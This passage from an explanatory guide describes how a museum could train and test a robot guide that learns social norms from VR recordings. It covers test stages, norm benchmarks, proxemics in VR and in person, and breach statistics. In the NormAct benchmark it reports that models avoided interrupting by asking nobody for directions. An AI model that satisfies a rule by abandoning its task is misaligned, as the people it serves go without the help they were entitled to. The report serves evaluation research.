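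Filtering becomes necessary when the museum adds recordings of ordinary visitors. It could use a strict detector to select clips for review, but let people decide which ones to delete. The reviewers should include people who use sign language, use wheelchairs or spend a lot of time in social VR. They should watch what happened before and after each incident, and check how often the detector flags each group. Its error rate could be 5% overall but much higher for people whose normal behaviour was rare in the training data.

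Run-time limits, such as never following a visitor who steps back, should apply however clean the recordings are.

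## Testing the agent where it will be used

The museum now has a trained guide with limits on where it may go. Releasing it among visitors would be the quickest way to find its remaining faults, but the visitors would suffer from them. A safer plan has four stages, and the museum moves on only when the results so far are good enough:

1. Replay recorded approaches that the engineers kept out of training, and compare the guide's choices with what the newcomer did.
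2. Repeat this with recordings of people who appear nowhere in the training data.
3. Invite new people into the virtual gallery to meet the guide live, where its small errors can add up.
4. Put the robot in a real room, with a member of staff holding a stop button.

Recordings of new people need a separate test stage because some participants will have attended several sessions. If the guide's predicted stopping distance is off by 12 cm for people it trained on and 25 cm for everyone else, it has partly learned the habits of individuals. Nearly all visitors will be new to the guide, so the engineers should expect an error closer to 25 cm in use. They should set aside recordings of about 60 people before training starts and test on them rarely, because repeatedly adjusting the guide to do well on those recordings would in effect train it on them.

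### Accurate predictions without a norm

Imagine the museum holds back 200 approaches. In 170 of them, the pair were silent when the newcomer arrived, and the newcomer spoke straight away. In the other 30, the pair were talking, and the newcomer waited. A guide that always speaks on arrival would make the right choice 85% of the time but interrupt every conversation.

NormGym, the set of simulated cafés and shops with hidden norms, avoids this problem because Li and colleagues designed every test errand so that the shortest route broke the norm. A route planner with no information about the norm completed every errand and broke the norm each time. The museum should likewise focus on scenes where the convenient action and the polite one differ, such as those where the pair keep talking for at least ten seconds after the guide arrives.

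Even then, the guide could do the right thing for the wrong reason. If the newcomers in the recordings waited beside paintings with long labels, the guide may have learned to wait near labels. It would then predict the recordings just as accurately as a guide that waits for people to finish talking. The two guides would behave differently only when a pair talked somewhere without a label.

### Changing one fact and keeping the positions

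Actors can play the same scene twice, standing in the same places but with one fact changed. The table lists some suggested pairs of scenes for the guide.

| What changes | One version | The other version | What the guide should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is present | Two friends are talking | One of the two is a guard who has called the guide over | Wait for the friends, but answer the guard |
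| Visitors' appearance | Two actors follow a script | Two actors of another ethnicity follow the same script | Behave the same way |
| Setting | An ordinary afternoon | A fire alarm | Wait in the afternoon, but speak at once during the alarm |
| Visitor's reaction | She turns to the guide and stops talking | She half raises a hand and stops talking | Speak if she turns, but stay quiet if she raises her hand |
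| An irrelevant habit | Bystanders stand still | Bystanders bob up and down | Behave the same way, without bobbing |

The museum should give credit only when the guide gets both versions in a pair right. Where the versions call for different behaviour, a guide that always waited would pass half of the scenes but none of the pairs.

Li and colleagues ran a test much like the one with the bobbing bystanders. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. This result is more encouraging than that of Wynn and colleagues, in whose experiment a newcomer copied a group's quirks along with its rule.

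Li and colleagues also tested whether a learned norm carried over to a room with a different layout. Claude Opus 5's success rate fell only from 55.3% to 51.3%. They had also trained small neural networks from scratch by trial and error, and the success rate of the better type fell from 12.7% to 2.0%. Those networks seem to have learned mainly where to go in one room. The museum will train its guide on recordings from a single virtual gallery, so the museum should rearrange the gallery's walls and paintings before testing the guide.

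### Choosing the right answer and acting on it

Testing a model with written questions is much cheaper than hiring actors. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on 1,077 first-person videos of everyday life. In one video, the camera wearer's hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wearer has to weigh helping against staying safe. The model chooses the best of five actions and then the best justification for it.

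People got both right 92.4% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 53.7%, and 22.1% when given the questions without the videos. Choosing the same option every time would have scored up to 25.3%. Over 70% of the models' errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and less than 25% from misperceiving the scene. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026.

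Even a high score on multiple-choice questions would not be enough to show that the guide can act well in the gallery. The questions list the possible actions, make it obvious that a decision is needed, and allow time to think. In the gallery, the guide has to notice that something matters, come up with an action, start it at the right moment, and then respond to what the visitors do next.

The newer NormAct benchmark comes closer to this because its models have to act. In one task, an agent is lost and needs directions. Some people nearby are in conversation, and someone else is free. Zhao and colleagues found that three models avoided interrupting in 68.7% of trials with no guidance, and in 92.7% when the instructions stated the rule. But the share of trials in which they both avoided interrupting and asked somebody for directions fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. In half of the trials with the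 rule stated, the models avoided interrupting by asking nobody.

A museum that counted only interruptions would consider this an improvement, so it should count the encounters in which the guide was polite and the visitors got their information. Zhao and colleagues scored what the models did and ignored their explanations, which is sensible for the guide too. For example, a guide that says it will wait while rolling towards the visitors has failed the test.

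### From an online game to a robot in a museum

The closest precedent for the museum's plan is Mars Escape, which MIT Media Lab's *Crowd-Sourcing* describes. In this online game, one player is an astronaut and the other a robot, and they have to collect five items before the oxygen runs out. Several items require teamwork:

- Only the robot can pick up a toxic canister.
- Only the astronaut can reach a journal on a high shelf.
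- A lock-box opens when both players stand in the same place.
- A small creature is hidden in one of 100 boxes. The astronaut can open them one at a time or ask the robot to X-ray them all.

Hundreds of pairs played the game online. The researchers trained a policy on what the players in the robot's role did, and when and in which situation they did it. They then built a physical version of the game at the Boston Museum of Science, where members of the public played it with a real robot.

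Chernova, DePalma and Breazeal (2011) report in *Crowdsourcing Real World Human-Robot Dialog and Teamwork through Online Multiplayer Games* that the robot's behaviour showed many of the patterns in the online recordings, and that participants rated it similarly to human partners in several important respects. In *Crowdsourcing Human-Robot Interaction*, Breazeal, DePalma and colleagues compared the autonomous robot with one that a person secretly operated, and it did as well as the operated one on several measures.

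This is good evidence that people in a virtual world can teach a robot what to do and say during a shared task, but weaker evidence that they can teach it manners. When Breazeal and colleagues watched the videos, they found that people improvised many of their interactions with the robot in response to what was happening between them, and that the task's design did not necessarily prompt these moments. They concluded that robots need to handle such moments well, which strongly affect how people feel about the interaction. Handling them is most of what a guide has to do when it joins somebody else's conversation.

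### From drawn paths to a moving robot

In *Learning Personalized Human-Aware Robot Navigation Using Virtual Reality Demonstrations* (de Heuvel, Corral and colleagues, 2022), 24 participants taught a robot how they would like it to drive past them. They put on a headset, stood in a virtual room or corridor, and drew a path on the floor with a hand controller, squeezing the trigger to set the robot's speed. The virtual robot then drove the path, and participants could redo the path if they disliked the result.

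Each person drew three to five paths for each of four positions in both places, 24 to 40 in total, which took about 20 minutes. The researchers trained a separate policy for each person and place, using a mixture of behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. The policies reflected individual preferences. For example, one participant's robot curved past within view, while another's kept to the wall.

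The policies also handled some situations nobody had demonstrated. When the researchers placed the virtual person in the robot's way, facing the wall, the robot drove straight past behind them. In the other new arrangements, it kept a distance similar to what the participant had drawn.

Participants then compared their personal policy with two standard navigation methods in VR. They found the personal policy more comfortable, less unpleasantly close and nearer to what they wanted, and all three differences were statistically significant. However, everyone saw the personal policy last, so the order may have favoured it.

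Finally, each personal policy drove a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, in a real room. Participants rated it on average 4.5 out of 5 for comfort and 4.3 for reflecting their preferences. They didn't see the standard methods on the real robot, so the ratings don't measure how much the personal training contributed. The task was also undemanding, since the robot drove at no more than 0.25 metres per second, about a fifth of walking pace, past one person standing still.

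A follow-up, *Learning Depth Vision-Based Personalized Robot Navigation From Dynamic Demonstrations in Virtual Reality* (2022), let the person walk around while the robot drove. The researchers recorded the demonstrations themselves, so the recordings may not represent what ordinary users want.

The path that transferred in this study was designed for a robot, whereas a behaviour log contains only what people did near each other. The study is therefore poor evidence for learning norms from logs, but its method would be useful to the museum. Twenty minutes of drawing per participant would show which approaches people want from a robot, and the engineers could compare these with the approaches newcomers made in the recordings.

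### The same robot at two distances

Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme point out in *Virtual reality check* that researchers have rarely tested whether people experience a robot in VR as they would in person. People seem to experience distance from a robot differently in VR. In *Comparing human-robot proxemics between virtual reality and the real world*, Rui Li (2018) measured how close people wanted to be to Pepper, a humanoid robot, and to a virtual copy of it, and found that their preferences were not consistent between the two.

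One possible reason is that people found the virtual Pepper more discomforting than the real one, as Li, van Almkerk and colleagues (2019) reported. They recommend checking how people perceive a robot before studying how they interact with it.

Participants' preferences did agree between more and less familiar virtual scenes. A museum could therefore test its guide in five virtual galleries, find the same preferred distance in each, and still have the wrong distance for the real gallery.

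The distance of 1.75 metres from the staged study is thus only a starting value for the robot. To correct it, the museum could ask 30 people to say "stop" as the avatar approaches them in VR, and again as the robot approaches them in person, with half of them meeting the robot first. If they stop the robot 15 cm further away than the avatar on average, the engineers should add 15 cm to the starting value.

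### Live sessions and the supervised trial

The live sessions in VR should include people the recordings largely missed. Each pair should meet one version of the guide, chosen at random, without knowing that there are others. *When May I Help You?* (2026) used a similar design, in which pairs tried to get out of an escape room with a robot as an extra partner. One puzzle required no help beyond optional hints, so it provided a baseline for how people used the robot when they didn't need it. The museum should likewise include some pairs who would rather be left alone, because a good guide should respect that preference.

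The physical trial could start in a closed-off part of the museum. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) describes a similar experiment at the Deutsches Museum in Munich, where researchers repeated an online survey with a real robot. They enclosed the area so that other visitors wouldn't distract the participants, and asked each participant, "What did you think the robot communicated?" In the guide's trial, the museum should ask the same question about the half-raised hand. If half of the visitors think the guide is waving goodbye, the signal needs to change, even if it matches the recordings well.

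A closed area also removes the noise and crowds that the guide will have to deal with, so the trial should move into the open gallery, first at quiet times and then at busy ones. Throughout, a member of staff should stay close enough to stop the robot. Whenever they stop it, the museum should count the breach it was about to commit, because otherwise the results would understate how often the robot breaks social norms.

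Some visitors will step back from a robot whatever it does. To allow for this, a hidden member of staff could operate the same robot for some of the pairs, as in the Mars Escape study. The difference between the two conditions would show how much of the discomfort comes from the guide's policy.

### Measures for the guide

The museum should choose its measures and pass marks before the trial, so that it can't adjust them to suit the results. The pass marks below are suggestions.

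| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Intrusion | The guide's own movement brings it within 1.6 metres of a visitor, unless the room is noisy or the visitor has invited it closer |
| Interruption | Its voice overlaps a visitor's turn by more than 120 milliseconds, as the visitor hears it |
| Stepping back | A visitor moves at least 20 cm away within three seconds of the guide stopping or speaking |
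| Comfort | Each visitor rates the encounter from 1 to 5 in private, and the lower rating of the pair counts |
| Usefulness | The visitors wanted information and received it |
| Group difference | The gap between groups on each of the other measures |

A single overall rating could hide important changes. *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) reports a trial in which people rated a museum robot, Alter-Ego, before and after meeting it. Their rating of its competence fell slightly, from 5.66 to 5.39, while their sense of closeness to it rose from 2.26 to 3.03. They asked it 7.3 questions on average, and its information covered only about half of them. The fall in perceived competence may therefore be due more to gaps in its knowledge than to its manners. If the guide's ratings fall, the museum will need separate questions about comfort and usefulness to find out why.

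The museum should also break its results down by group. Suppose visitors step back in 15 of 300 encounters, or 5%. If 30 of the encounters involved wheelchair users, and they stepped back in six of them, the rate is 20% for wheelchair users and 3.3% for everyone else. The guide may be measuring its distance from the visitor's head when the wheelchair's footrests are much closer. Visitors could volunteer the information about themselves needed for this breakdown in the questionnaire.

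### What 300 clean encounters would prove

The museum would want almost no serious breaches, which it might define as touching a visitor, coming within 45 cm of one, blocking an exit, or following somebody who has walked away.

Suppose the trial has 300 independent encounters and no serious breaches. If the true rate of breaches is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

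(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The true rate could therefore still be almost 1%, which at 300 approaches a day would mean about three serious breaches daily. The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of encounters, so the museum would need about 3,000 encounters without a serious breach to bring it down to 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent. If the 300 consisted of 60 pairs who each met the guide five times, and the outcome depended entirely on the pair, the trial would provide only 60 independent results and the limit would be 4.9%. The limit is also much higher for small groups. With no breaches in 30 encounters with wheelchair users, the rate for them could be as high as 9.5%.

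If the robot commits a serious breach and the engineers retrain it, the count has to restart from zero, because the earlier encounters were with a different policy. Restarting would be tedious with a robot, which is a good reason to find as many faults as possible in VR. But clean encounters in VR can't be added to the physical total, since the avatar can't bump into anyone.

It would take far too long to prove by trial alone that very rare breaches are rare enough. For contact and blocked exits, the museum should rely mainly on the run-time limits and test those directly, for example by having staff step suddenly into the robot's path.

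### Tracing a failure to its cause

Similar symptoms can have different causes, so the engineers should look at which stage a fault first appeared in before they retrain anything.

| Failure | How it shows | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands too close to nearly everyone | Visitors step back in VR and in person | The distances came from users who teleported, or from a software boundary | Choosing the recordings |
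| Seems polite as an avatar but too close as a robot | Comfort falls only in the physical trial | People react differently to a physical body | Checking personal space, with new measurements in person |
| Talks over visitors | Interruptions cluster just after short silences | The training data left out the system's delay | Checking turn-taking |
| Hardly ever speaks | Few interruptions, but few visitors learn anything | Silence dominates the examples, or the penalty for annoying people is too high | Training |
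| Gets stuck between two people | Good results on recordings, poor ones live | The recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes | Training, with staff taking over to demonstrate |
| Behaves well only in a familiar room | Errors rise when the walls move | The policy learned places instead of positions relative to people | Training |
| Makes one group uncomfortable | That group steps back more often | The recordings contain too few of its members | Working out whose norms the recordings hold |
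| Points at the wrong painting | Visitors name a different one | The robot copied the arm's angle instead of its target | Checking gesture |
| Follows people who leave | The distance stays constant as a visitor walks away | Following got past the filter, and the run-time limit failed | Keeping harassment out |
| Moves just like one participant | Staff recognise her walk | She supplied too many clips, and the model memorised them | Consent, then retraining with a cap on each person's clips |
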